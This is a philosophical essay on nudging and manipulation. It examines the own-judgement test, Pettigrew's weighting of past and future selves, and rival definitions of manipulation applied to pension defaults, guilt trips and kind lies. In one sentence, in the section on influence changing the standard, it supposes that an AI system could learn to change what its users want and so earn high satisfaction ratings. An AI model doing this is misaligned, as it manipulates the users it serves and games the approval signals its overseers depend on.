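Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who thinks the first two classes are much smaller than advocates of nudging suppose. Sugden accepts the own-judgement test for people like Ted, who say they are failing to do what they want, but he doubts that many people see their habits this way. In most other cases, he argues, the advocate has to imagine a rational person inside the real one, with stable preferences that bias stops the real person from acting on. The nudge supposedly gives this inner person what he or she wanted. Sugden sees no good psychological reason to believe the inner person exists, and if there is no such person, the advocate is deciding what is good for somebody else.

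Psychologists' own findings support him. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, notes that people often make up their preferences at the moment of choice, which is why defaults and displays affect them so much. If a worker has no settled view about pensions, a default cannot reveal one. Hausman also describes a friend with borderline diabetes who has two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and nobody made her eat it. A policymaker who has never met her cannot tell whether she is a disciplined person who slipped or someone who loves food and has never quite shaken off a strict upbringing, in which case her regret does not reflect what she really wants.

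Sunstein replies in part that he and Thaler meant the test to limit the paternalism of nudging, not to show that nudging isn't paternalistic. A satnav is better than the driver at finding a route, but the driver picks the destination, and many nudges work in the same way. He also surveyed about 200 people online to check Sugden's claim about self-control. He told them that many people have an issue of self-control, "whether large or small", and asked whether they had one too. Seventy per cent said they did, which is unsurprising because the question asked them to admit so little. Sugden's doubt is about particular choices, and someone who agrees that she sometimes eats too much has not said that today's slice of cake was a mistake.

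Sugden's objection is weaker against Edna's case. The university could have asked her whether she wanted to join before it changed the default, so her case doesn't require assuming an inner rational person. The objection succeeds against Mary's employer, and against any policy that infers what people truly want from what the policymaker would want.

Hausman would give up the search for true preferences and rely on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people, such as saving for retirement and eating less sugar. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food where people will see it cannot know whether any particular diner benefits, but will probably help many diners and do little harm. This standard has the advantage that a nudge cannot change it, since moving the salad does not affect whether salad is good for people. But the standard applies to populations, so we cannot use it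 to tell whether the nudge helps a diner who has thought about the choice and would rather have the cake. It is also little help with big personal choices, for which there are no reliable rules of thumb.

### A nudge into parenthood

Having a child is a choice of that kind, and it can change what a person values. Pettigrew takes up a worry that the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein had raised about such choices. Imagine a woman who is deciding whether to adopt. At present she would rather stay child-free, because she values her friendships, her voluntary work and the money she can give away. She also knows from talking to parents that, if she did adopt, she would probably come to love the child so much that she could not wish for her old life back. The government nudges her towards adoption, and she adopts. Pettigrew gives invented numbers for how much she values each life:

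| When she makes the judgement | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After staying child-free | 12 | 8 |

Before the nudge, she thinks adoption would leave her 4 units worse off, but afterwards she thinks it has left her 124 units better off. If the own-judgement test uses her later view, the nudge passes easily, even though the government pushed her towards a life she did not want and she came to approve only because she changed.

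The opposite nudge would also pass. If the government had steered her away from adoption, she would have stayed child-free, kept valuing that life at 12 and the other at 8, and been content. She is in Mary's position, with much more at stake. The later test also does little to limit the method. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a shorter version of the argument, adds that she might be grateful even if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail, because she now values the outcome so highly.

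Later gladness can be a bad guide even when nobody is nudging. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and will not wish for a different one. She would then be glad she had not waited, but that is no reason to conceive now.

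Requiring the person's approval both before and after a nudge would rule out the nudge for the woman who prefers to stay child-free, because she would refuse beforehand. But Pettigrew shows that this test would still allow some nudges that it should block. Suppose a different woman values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If she stays child-free, she will keep these values and feel slight regret. If she adopts, she will become much less satisfied with everything, and will value her life as a parent at 12 and the child-free alternative at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the test, even though it takes her from a life she would have valued at 120 to one she values at 12.

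### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a series of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. The value of a possible life is a weighted average of the values that the selves who would live it assign to it. The present self owes every other self some weight, unless that self has morally abhorrent values. It may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices, or to a future self whom the decision will affect heavily. It may also give less weight to a future self in whom it does not recognise itself. A nudge is legitimate if it leads to the life with the higher average and the person favours it on this basis both before and after the nudge.

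Suppose each woman gives her present self three times the weight of her future self. For the first woman, life as a parent is worth (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, while a child-free life is worth 12, because she would value it at 12 throughout. For the second woman, life as a parent is worth (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, while staying child-free is worth 120. So the test rules out the nudge that would have made the second woman miserable, as Pettigrew wanted.

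It also lets the government nudge the first woman into adopting, a result Pettigrew had earlier called wrong. He accepts it because her future self also matters and will value the new life enormously. His reasoning has some appeal, since people who become parents are not deluded about loving their children, and it would be strange to ignore 128 units of value because they arrive later.

The problem is that the future self needs very little weight for the nudge to count as legitimate. If the woman's future self gets a share w of the weight, then life as a parent is worth 8(1 − w) + 128w, which is 8 + 120w. This exceeds 12 whenever w is more than 1/30. So the nudge is legitimate even if she gives 96% of the weight to her present self, who does not want a child. The more devotion an influence produces, the less weight the future self needs, and the less the person's present values can do to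 rule the influence out. If adopting made the woman value parenthood at 1,208 instead of 128, a weight of just over 1/300 would be enough.

A cult that made its members devoted enough could pass in the same way. Pettigrew could exclude members whose new values are morally abhorrent, but many cults ask only for a life of prayer and farm work. Counting people's objections to the method does not reliably rule out such cases either. Suppose the government had blackmailed the first woman into adopting, and her present self therefore valued that future at 0 instead of 8, and her later self at 78 instead of 128. Life as a parent would still be worth 19.5, and the blackmail would pass. The calculation also works only if her numbers before and after are on the same scale. If becoming a parent mainly leads people to speak more warmly about their lives, 128 overstates what she has gained, and it is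 hard to see how anyone would check.

A government would have to know these weights before it acted. Pettigrew suggests it could learn about them from what people say and from their past choices. A woman who says she does not recognise herself in the parent she would become probably gives that future self very little weight. But many people have never considered the question and have no weights to discover. For them, he says, the government would need strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favour the nudge. He admits that this knowledge is "hard to come by" in either case.

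Pettigrew also considers a government that nudges the woman towards adoption when she has set no weights, but would have set them in favour of staying child-free if she had thought about it. He thinks this is wrong because governments should not have the power to shape what their citizens want, and he compares such a nudge to party propaganda in schools. He thinks it need not violate her autonomy, at least if autonomy requires only that people endorse their values on reflection, because she does endorse hers after adopting. His reason for objecting is convincing, but it concerns who is influencing her and how much power they have, so it would hold however happy she became.

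### When influence changes the standard

Barnes (2024), in *Repudiated Preferences*, thinks the search for true preferences keeps failing because it tries to answer two questions at once: which preferences a person must satisfy to be as well off as possible, and which preferences a nudge may aim at without objection. Barnes imagines a boy who enjoys tinkering with electronics and would, if left alone, become an apprentice electrician. His school nudges every pupil towards university. He goes, and is later glad he did. He may even be better off, but the school has still made it harder for him to plan his own life, and his later gladness does not change that.

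The boy's approval is also poor evidence that he is better off. The own-judgement test measures benefit by the person's own values. This works for Edna, who had her values before the university did anything and could have been disappointed by the result. The test fails when the influence also supplies the values by which the person will judge it, because whoever changes people thoroughly enough will get their approval whether or not they are better off. An AI system that learned to change what its users want could get high satisfaction ratings in the same way.

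A randomised trial might not expose the problem. Suppose researchers nudged half of a large group of women like the first one into adopting, left the other half alone, and asked everyone some years later how much they valued their lives. The parents would average 128 and the others 12. The trial would correctly measure the nudge's effect on these answers, but it could not show whether adopting had given the parents more of what they already wanted or had changed what they wanted. Asking the women about their aims beforehand would reveal that the nudge had gone against those aims, though not that the old aims were wiser than the new ones.

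People sometimes change their values for the better, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every preference that an influence has altered. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who used to enjoy talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings persuaded him to stop, and he now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. He did not want to stop beforehand, so his approval, like the adoptive mother's, came only after the influence had worked. But if the warnings were accurate, his reason for approving does not depend on his having changed, because phoning while driving was just as dangerous when he enjoyed it. The mother approves because she loves a child she would never have met if the nudge had failed.

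## What other test could mark the line?

If neither measured benefit nor later approval can separate help from manipulation, the difference probably lies in how the influence works. Philosophers have proposed several tests of this kind. It is easier to compare them on the same four cases, all of which leave the person better off:

- An employer enrols new staff in a good pension plan automatically. Page 12 of the contract explains this and how to opt out, and the employer relies on inertia to keep people in.
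- A health ministry puts a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets. The photograph is accurate, and it frightens a smoker into giving up.
- As in Stokke's example, a doctor tells a patient that she will almost certainly go blind unless she exercises more, although the risk is tiny. The patient starts exercising and her heart is healthier for it.
- A woman wants her brother to see a doctor about a mole. Every evening she goes on about how worried their mother is, until he feels much guiltier than she thinks he deserves. He knows exactly what she is doing. In the end he goes, and the doctor removes an early cancer.

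### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". They call an influence hidden when people are not aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A related paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

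The doctor's lie is hidden, since it would fail if the patient knew the real risk, but the photograph is not. The pension default is harder to classify, because a person can be unaware that someone is nudging them or unaware of how the nudge works. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, separate these two kinds of ignorance, and both are common. They checked 14 experiments on food placement and found none in which the researchers had told people what they had moved or why it would affect them. The pension employer has disclosed more, since anyone can read about the default on page 12, although few will, and fewer still will realise that the employer is counting on their inertia. If page 12 makes the influence easy to discover, the default is not manipulation by this test.

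The guilt trip is the main counterexample. The brother can see what his sister is doing, but guilt trips are among the most familiar forms of manipulation. One response, from the philosopher Radim Belohrad, is that the manipulator's real intentions must be hidden, even if the influence is not. This fits a colleague who flatters you because he wants your job. But the sister's intention is obvious, and so is the intention of a teenager who nags for a new phone, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia.

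A better reply is a weaker claim. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggests that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it, but that there are other kinds of manipulation. This is reasonable, but we still need another test for the guilt trip.

Being hidden also probably isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. A nurse who speaks slowly to calm a frightened patient influences him in a way he probably doesn't notice, and nobody would call her manipulative. Susser and colleagues could answer that a calm voice does not subvert anyone's decision. That seems right, but their answer then depends heavily on what "subversion" means, which is hard to explain without saying what it is to decide well.

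### Does manipulation make people reason worse?

Jason Hanna's definition, which he may intend for only some types of manipulation, requires both that manipulators intentionally use nonrational means and that these means make the person's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin's proposal that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" sounds similar. But Gorin adds that manipulation need not interfere with the person's reasoning, so someone could manipulate you while you reason perfectly well.

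Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. Your reasoning has been fine throughout, and you may even have made better decisions than usual. Gorin thinks you were still manipulated, because a manipulator cares only about whether a reason will work on you, and sometimes a good reason works best.

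This is a strong counterexample to Hanna's test, because you came to trust him by reasoning well from good evidence, and you still have a complaint about having come to trust him. One could reply that the plan was manipulative but the advice was not. If the advice was about your mortgage, that would explain why you have no complaint about the mortgage, but it would not remove your complaint about the trust.

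Hanna's test gives sensible results for most of the four cases. The photograph may work through fear, but a smoker who had never taken the danger seriously will probably think about smoking more clearly after seeing it. The guilt trip makes the brother's deliberation worse, because he gives his mother's worry more weight than it deserves, even though he reaches a better decision. The default is less clear. Most new staff would not have thought about pensions anyway, so the default can hardly make their thinking worse. But if the alternative was a form that made everybody choose, the default makes people think less than they would have. The benefit test had the same problem with baselines.

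The default does worse on Gorin's test, because inertia would keep people in a terrible plan as firmly as in a good one. But the employer may have chosen the plan for good reasons. To apply the test, we have to decide whether the employer's choice or the staff's response should track reasons.

We also have to decide what a reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that philosophers use the word in many senses, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons, and doubts that anyone can evaluate tests of this kind until their defenders pick one. In the lie about blindness, the patient's heart gives her an excellent objective reason to exercise, so the lie gets her to do what she has most reason to do. Exercising is also a sensible response to what she believes. The test counts the lie as manipulation only if it requires people to act on real considerations, and she has no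 real prospect of going blind. Massimo Renzo's version handles such lies by covering people who do the right thing for the wrong reason.

### Does manipulation put people in a faulty state of mind?

Under Noggle's 1996 definition, a person manipulates someone if they try to make that person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states, so the definition does not have to specify what a reason is. The doctor's lie counts because she knows the belief is false, and the guilt trip counts because the sister thinks her brother does not deserve to feel so guilty.

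On this account, influence is manipulative when the influencer is trying to move the person away from the ideal, and no method is manipulative in itself. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to take their suffering as seriously as it deserves. He calls this a kind of counselling, even though it is not an argument. The photograph of the lung is also counselling if the ministry thinks that smokers are not frightened enough, but it would be manipulation if the ministry thought that they already had a fair idea of the danger and wanted to make them panic.

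Gorin objects that this account overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator wants people to do what they have good reason to do. But Gorin seems to confuse a person's state of mind with what the person then does. The doctor wants her patient to do something sensible, but her lie is still manipulation on Noggle's account because it gives the patient a false belief.

Klenk has a better objection. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad first wants pupils to eat salad. The manager accepts that they may choose it for a poor reason, but isn't trying to make them do so. Klenk thinks this is manipulation, but Noggle's definition excludes it because it requires an attempt to produce the fault. The pension default passes Noggle's test for the same reason. The employer would fail it only by trying to stop staff thinking about their pensions, since Noggle holds that people should ideally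 pay attention to whatever is relevant to their choice.

### Who decides what counts as a fault?

Suppose a canteen manager believes, from an out-of-date book, that butter is far more dangerous than it is. She puts a photograph of a blocked artery above the butter dish. She thinks it frightens people as much as they ought to be frightened, but it frightens them too much. She has manipulated them if the test depends on the facts, but not if it depends on what the influencer believes.

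Noggle chose the influencer's standard for two reasons. First, lying works this way, since someone who says the earth is flat and believes it is mistaken but not lying. Second, a rule against manipulation is of little use unless people can tell when they are breaking it, and they can only go by what they believe.

The obvious worry is that sincere fanatics will pass the test. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, discusses Hanna's example of a cult leader who uses the usual recruiting tactics and sincerely believes they help recruits see the truth. Hanna thinks the leader's sincerity does not clear him, and prefers an objective standard. Dunstan replies by pointing to "love bombing", a common cult tactic of showering a recruit with affection. The leader may be sincere about his theology, but he knows the affection is exaggerated, so he is deliberately giving recruits a false belief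 about how much people care for them. He manipulates them in that respect, even if he thinks he is otherwise improving them.

This handles the case of the cult leader well, but it works only where the method involves a pretence. The canteen manager isn't pretending, so by Noggle's standard she is merely wrong about butter.

An objective standard has the opposite problem. Suppose a second doctor believes the risk of blindness is tiny but tells the patient it is grave, and it happens to be grave. A purely objective test would clear this doctor because the patient now has a true belief, even though she did what the first doctor did, with the same intention. Hanna's condition about method would clear the honest adviser who misread the pension fees, but not the canteen manager, because the manager's photograph works through fear.

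Noggle distinguishes between acting manipulatively and being manipulated, which suggests using each standard for a different purpose. The influencer's standard is better for deciding whether the canteen manager has behaved badly, and she seems to have done nothing worse than trust a bad book. The objective standard is better for deciding what her customers need. They have an exaggerated fear of butter, so someone should take the photograph down.

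But the test cannot rest entirely on the influencer's standards. Dunstan imagines a man, Casanova, who thinks people ought to believe whatever will attract the person they are pursuing. If his ideals counted, he could fill a friend's head with falsehoods without manipulating him. Dunstan therefore keeps the ideals fixed, so that a belief should be true whatever Casanova thinks. The influencer's view decides only whether a particular belief counts as true.

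### What about pressure that involves no falsehood?

Klenk describes a terrible cook, Mark, who tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, her belief in the threat is true and her alarm is appropriate. Nothing is wrong with her state of mind, but Mark is clearly manipulating her.

Noggle has since extended his theory to deal with such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the new version, which he calls the Mistake Account and published as a book in 2025. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. A faulty state of mind is one sort of mistake, and another is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against your own judgement about what is best. Carola may think she ought not to give in to this sort of thing, but give in because she can't bear a scene. The sister's brother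 might do the same. Even if he felt no guiltier than he should, she would be manipulating him if he still thought the appointment was a waste of time and went because she had worn him down.

On the Mistake Account, the pension default can manipulate one employee and not another. Edna, who had always meant to join her university's plan, makes no mistake when the default puts her in it. A colleague who has decided to opt out but keeps putting off the form stays in through weakness of will. An employer that relies on that weakness is manipulating the colleague, however good the pension is.

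However, people sometimes give in to pressure sensibly. Another of Klenk's characters, Taylor, hates drinking but joins in to keep a cheap room in a fraternity house. If he has correctly decided that the room is worth it, he has made no mistake, so under this account his housemates have not manipulated him. Yet Klenk treats this kind of peer pressure as a standard example of manipulation.

A defender could say that Taylor has made a bargain, and that Mark's act is closer to coercion if Carola calmly decides to eat the lunch rather than see her husband injured. Both replies are plausible, but neither fits the brother's case if he decides that one appointment is less trouble than another month of his sister's nagging. She has not offered him anything in return, and an evening of nagging is too mild a threat to be coercion. Either she has not manipulated him, or manipulation does not always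 need a mistake.

Philosophers have not settled which test separates helping from manipulating. De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* a September 2026 issue in which Noggle and Shlomo Cohen respond to each other's theories, and a March 2027 issue in which four more authors comment on the exchange.

### Does the influencer care whether people see their reasons?

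Klenk's own theory is that manipulators are careless about whether their method shows people the reasons they have. He sets two conditions, and an influencer who fails either is manipulating. First, the influencer must have chosen the method because it shows people their reasons, and would have chosen a different one if it did not. Second, the method must actually show people those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this without any argument, if it leads people to recognise a reason they have and so makes them more likely to act on it.

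Pressure clearly fails this test, because Mark would say whatever got the lunch eaten, and the sister would say whatever got her brother to the clinic. The doctor who lies about blindness also fails, as does the employer, who chose the default because it enrolls more people in the plan and would have chosen it whether or not it taught anyone about pensions.

On Klenk's view, whether the ministry is manipulating smokers with the photograph of the lung depends on its motives. Suppose a picture of a puppy would have persuaded more smokers to quit. If the ministry would have used the puppy instead, it cared only about the effect, and it is manipulating smokers even with the lung. It is not manipulating them if it would have kept the lung because the lung shows them what they are risking.

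It seems strange that whether an accurate photograph on a packet is manipulation should depend on whether officials would have used a picture of a puppy instead. Similarly, a charity might test ten leaflets and print the one that raises the most money, which happens to be the fairest and clearest. Its readers have little to complain about. Klenk can reply that manipulation is not necessarily wrong. On his view, lovers may manipulate each other legitimately, parents often manipulate small children, and whether this is wrong depends on what we owe people in that setting. This reply saves the test but makes "manipulation" a much weaker accusation.

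Klenk's second condition causes another problem if we take it literally. The honest adviser who misread the pension fees did not show the workers their real reasons, so she fails the condition and counts as a manipulator. Klenk can't want this result, since the adviser cared a great deal about getting the reasons across. Elsewhere he says that manipulators lack the *intention* to reveal reasons, and the condition makes more sense if it concerns what the influencer is trying to do. The adviser then passes, and so does the canteen manager if she chose her photograph to make people understand a danger she believed in.

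Dunstan borrows some of this to extend Noggle's theory to reckless manipulators, who do not set out to give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion but make no effort to avoid doing so. This would cover an employer who does not want staff to be confused about their pension but does not mind if they are.

### Did the person agree to it?

All the tests so far depend on what the influencer was doing or what happened in the other person's mind. Another option is a consent test, under which an influence is not manipulation if the person understands what it is and how it works, and freely agrees to it beforehand.

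The clearest example is what Reijula and Hertwig call "self-nudging", in which people learn how nudges work and then use them to arrange their own surroundings. Somebody who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, where it hardens, so that they have to wait before they can spread it. Somebody who wants to exercise more can tell their colleagues and appoint one as a referee, who can make them wear a rival football team's shirt for a day if they fail. These methods use inconvenience and embarrassment, which are not reasons, but nothing is hidden from the person being nudged. Reijula and Hertwig argue that self-nudging therefore avoids the worry about manipulation and increases people's autonomy. They say their examples are only illustrations that nobody has yet tested.

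Consent could mark the line. If the brother had told his sister to keep nagging him until he saw a doctor, her nagging would have been a favour. Consent gives a better result here than Klenk's test, which would still count the nagging as manipulation because she would be saying whatever worked.

Nobody agreed to anything in the four cases as they stand, though, so under the consent test all of them are manipulation, including the photograph. An ordinary explanation would be manipulation too, because people do not ask permission before giving someone a reason. The test therefore has to apply only to influence that is not rational persuasion, and we need another test to identify that influence. Consent is better understood as an excuse than as a definition. It can remove the objection to an influence that would otherwise be manipulative.

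Consent is also hard to get in some cases. An employer who asks each new employee whether they want to be enrolled learns who wants the pension and no longer needs the default. Asking the patient to agree to the lie about blindness would reveal that the risk is tiny, and the lie would no longer work. She could, however, tell her doctor in general terms to say anything that would get her exercising.

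Someone who agrees in the morning may change their mind at night. Suppose a woman asks her husband to hide the biscuits, then begs him for one at ten o'clock. If he refuses, he is doing what she asked, but before falsely telling her that they have run out, he needs to know whether she agreed to that too. Reijula and Hertwig admit that no self-nudge is neutral between a person's impulses and their self-restraint, and that someone who nudged themselves constantly might end up with a rigid and joyless life. They think that too little self-control causes far more suffering than too much. That may be true of most people, but it doesn't settle whether the husband should follow his wife's earlier request or her later one.

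### Can a nudge cancel one bias with another?

Gorin describes a severely depressed patient whose illness stops her from making the decision she would make and stand by if she were well. Her doctor uses a framing effect to get her to make it, exploiting one distortion to offset another.

Suppose that 90% of patients survive an operation, but depression makes the chance feel like 70% to one patient. If hearing her doctor say "90% survive" makes it feel like 85%, her error shrinks from 20 points to 5. The doctor passes Hanna's test, because the patient is deliberating with a more accurate idea of the risk. The doctor also passes Noggle's tests, because the doctor is moving her fear closer to where it should be and is not leading her into a mistake.

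These verdicts are the same whether or not the operation succeeds, so this test is distinct from the benefit test. But they depend on the doctor knowing how large the distortion is. If the depression had taken off only 5 points, the same words would have left the patient 10 points too hopeful, and her deliberation would have been worse than if the doctor had not tried to correct for the distortion.

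The hidden-influence test gives the opposite answer. The doctor is manipulating the patient, however accurate her judgement becomes, because she doesn't know how the wording affects her and is in no condition to work it out. On Klenk's test, the answer depends on whether the doctor chose the wording to help her see the risk properly or just to get a signature. Consent could settle it if she had said, when she was well, "If I ever get this low again, put things to me as hopefully as you honestly can."

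Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong, not even pro tanto. The patient is not responding properly to reasons, and the doctor is aiming at a choice that the patient's own values support. It seems more natural to say that the doctor is helping her to think, if the framing corrects her view of the risk. If it only leads her to the right answer and leaves her as confused as before, Gorin's description is better.

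The pension default does not offset a bias in this way, because it makes nobody's judgement about pensions more accurate.

### Where do the tests agree?

| Test | Savings default | Lung photograph | Kind lie | Open guilt trip | What we would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if page 12 is not enough | No | Yes | No | What the person knew or could easily find out |
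| Worse deliberation | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | How the person reasoned, and how they would have reasoned otherwise |
| Failure to track reasons | Yes, if inertia has to track them | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Whether the influence would have changed if the reasons had |
| Faulty state of mind | No, unless the employer wants staff not to think | No | Yes | Yes | What the influencer thought was true and appropriate |
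| Any induced mistake | Only for staff who mean to leave | No | Yes | Yes | The above, and what the person judged best |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Only if the ministry cared just about the effect | Yes | Yes | Why the influencer chose this method |
| No informed consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | What the person understood and agreed to |

("Yes" means that the influence is manipulation on that test.)

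The kind lie is manipulation under every test, despite the good it does. The same may not be true of lies like the one the police told the widow, which was not meant to change what she did. Cohen (2023) warns in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that philosophers disagree so much about what "manipulation" and "deception" mean that they risk arguing past each other.

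The hidden-influence test is the only one that doesn't classify the guilt trip as manipulation, which is a good reason to doubt that it is a complete definition. Most of the tests don't classify the photograph as manipulation either. The main disagreement is over the default, and whether it matters that people end up with a pension without having thought about it. Klenk thinks it does. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the default isn't manipulation because the employer isn't trying to lead anyone astray.

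Nobody could work out these answers from enrolment figures, quit rates or clinic records alone, but some of the facts in the last column are easier to find than others. An investigator can check what an employer disclosed, or ask staff what they understood and agreed to. Finding out how an influence affected people's reasoning requires an experiment, or at least careful interviews.

The influencer's beliefs and motives are the hardest to discover. Klenk is fairly optimistic, and suggests asking whether the influencer passed over a method that would have shown people their reasons. For example, the minutes of a meeting might show that an employer considered sending a clear letter about the pension and decided against it because fewer people would join. Noggle is more pessimistic. He thinks it is so difficult to tell whether a stranger has acted manipulatively that blame and punishment are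 poor ways to discourage manipulation, and that encouraging people to examine their own intentions would be better.

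## If manipulation does the person good, what is wrong with it?

Some influence is manipulation on nearly every test and still does people a great deal of good, so what, if anything, is wrong with it? A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this hard to answer. Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner. Later she is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. Suppose, for example, he tells her that their friends are tired of the situation and will drop her if she goes back, which he knows is false. Tonya can't face losing them, so she stays away, and she is safer and happier for it.

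According to the Encyclopedia, it is plausible that Irving did nothing wrong on balance, but also that what he did was still pro tanto wrong, because it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. The main explanations of why manipulation is wrong differ on whether what he did was pro tanto wrong.

### Is harm the only thing wrong with manipulation?

Few philosophers think harm fully explains what is wrong with manipulation, although most would agree that harm makes it worse. Manipulators often act at other people's expense. Manipulation within a relationship can lead to subordination and abuse, and Tonya's partner may well have manipulated her. It can also draw people into exploitative contracts or weaken democratic institutions. But if harm were the whole explanation, there would be nothing wrong with Irving's lie, and he would have had no reason to look for an honest way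 of helping.

Someone who thinks that only harm matters could reply that the lie was risky. If it had failed, Tonya would have gone back to her partner believing that she had no friends left to ring. That is a serious objection to Irving's tactic, but it does not apply to every tactic. Suppose he had instead told her that a friend had already paid the deposit on a flat for her, and had then quietly paid it himself. This lie carries much less risk, but he still seems to have some reason to prefer the truth.

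People who care only about welfare can give a more general reason to object to manipulation. According to *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), manipulation replaces people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who probably know less about those lives and lack critical information. Irving may not know why Tonya is wavering. Perhaps her partner has threatened to come after her, and she has worked out that going back for a month is the safest way to plan a proper escape.

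John Stuart Mill similarly argued that people know their own interests best. According to Grill's *Paternalism* (2012), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Mill was too optimistic, because people overlook consequences, have passing desires, act under inner compulsion and fall for subtle manipulation by others. Any of these could be true of Tonya. So the welfare argument gives Irving a good reason to doubt himself, but if he knows enough and is right, it gives Tonya no grounds for complaint.

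### Has Tonya lost any autonomy?

Many philosophers think that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Tonya's case is a problem for this view, because she made her decision freely and Irving helped her carry it out. She will probably also have more control over her life away from her partner. If manipulation is wrong only when and because it undermines autonomy, Irving seems to have done nothing wrong.

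A defender of the autonomy explanation could accept that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a more plausible reply, that the lie reduces Tonya's autonomy for a time but increases it overall. On this view, Irving was right on balance because of the overall gain, though another method would have been better because of the temporary loss. This reply treats autonomy as something we can add up over a life. It will not satisfy people who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even when doing so gives them more of it later.

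It is also hard to say what Tonya lost. One reason to think false beliefs reduce autonomy is that they make it harder for people to achieve their chosen ends. But Tonya's chosen end was to stay away from her partner, and her false belief helped her do it. She must have lost something else, presumably the chance to decide knowing the truth about her friends. That loss may last. If Irving never corrects the lie, she could spend years thinking her friends would have abandoned her, and trust them less because of it.

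The autonomy explanation also depends on why Tonya is wavering. Grill distinguishes between replacing someone's judgement with your own and replacing their agency with your own. The second can happen when a person prefers one option but fails to act on it through weakness of will. If Tonya still thinks she should stay away but can feel herself giving in, Irving is supplying the determination she lacks, and he can fairly say that he is supporting her autonomy. But if she has reconsidered and now believes the relationship could work, he is using her old judgement, which he happens to share, to defeat her new one. He may be right about the partner, but he is no longer helping her do what she thinks best.

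Irving will be tempted to assume that Tonya is only being weak. He might reason that nobody would freely go back to such a person, so her partner must have manipulated her into wanting to. The Encyclopedia describes the writer Sarah Skwire's warning against this kind of inference. She thought two economists were too quick to conclude that consumers must be victims of manipulation when they made choices the economists found irrational. Irving's suspicion is more reasonable than theirs because he knows that the partner is abusive, but he still needs some evidence beyond his disagreement with Tonya.

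### Is Irving using her?

Another explanation starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Irving did not care whether Tonya's friends would really drop her, only whether the thought would keep her at home. But this explanation can forbid too much. Kant had a very intellectual idea of rational agency, and if respecting Tonya meant treating her as that sort of agent, it would be wrong for Irving even to let her see how frightened he was for her.

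Massimo Renzo offers a subtler version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. Renzo thinks that manipulation works through a person's ability to act on reasons and does not bypass it. Tonya reasons quite well. She wants to keep her friends and believes she would lose them if she went back, so she stays away. Irving supplied the false belief because he could predict what she would conclude from it. In Renzo's terms, he has co-opted her practical agency and used her own reasoning as a means to his end.

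The obvious objection is that the end was Tonya's own. Renzo replies that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal cares about your happiness, but does not treat you as "free to choose whether to pursue your own ends and how". The manipulator still imposes an end on you, namely that you reach your goal. Tonya wanted to stay away but could have changed her mind, and Irving wanted her to stay away even then.

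We can test this by imagining that Tonya had agreed beforehand. Grill discusses Odysseus, who asked his sailors to tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. The sailors who refused to untie him were either not being paternalistic or were taking part in what some call "self-paternalism". Suppose that on the day she left, Tonya had told Irving to say whatever it took to stop her going back. His lie would have had the same content and the same result, but he would have been following her instructions, and much of the objection to it would disappear. Renzo's explanation fits this well, because her request changes whose end the lie serves.

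Honest persuasion is a harder test for Renzo. Suppose Irving had argued truthfully with Tonya all evening until she agreed to stay away. He would have had the same end and relied on the same ability to reason, and he might have been just as determined. Presumably he would not have imposed an end on her, because she could have weighed his arguments and rejected them. But then the lie is wrong because Irving pursued his end in a way that did not leave the choice to her, not because he had an end for her. That is very close to saying that he reduced her autonomy.

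The word "merely" raises another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that saying you are using someone need not be a criticism, but adding the word "just" suggests wrongdoing. Irving lied for Tonya's sake, so it sounds odd to say that he was just using her. Renzo could reply that Irving cared about her happiness but treated her reasoning merely as a means. It is unclear whether that is enough, and the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld notes that many people think it impossible to specify precisely when someone breaks Kant's rule.

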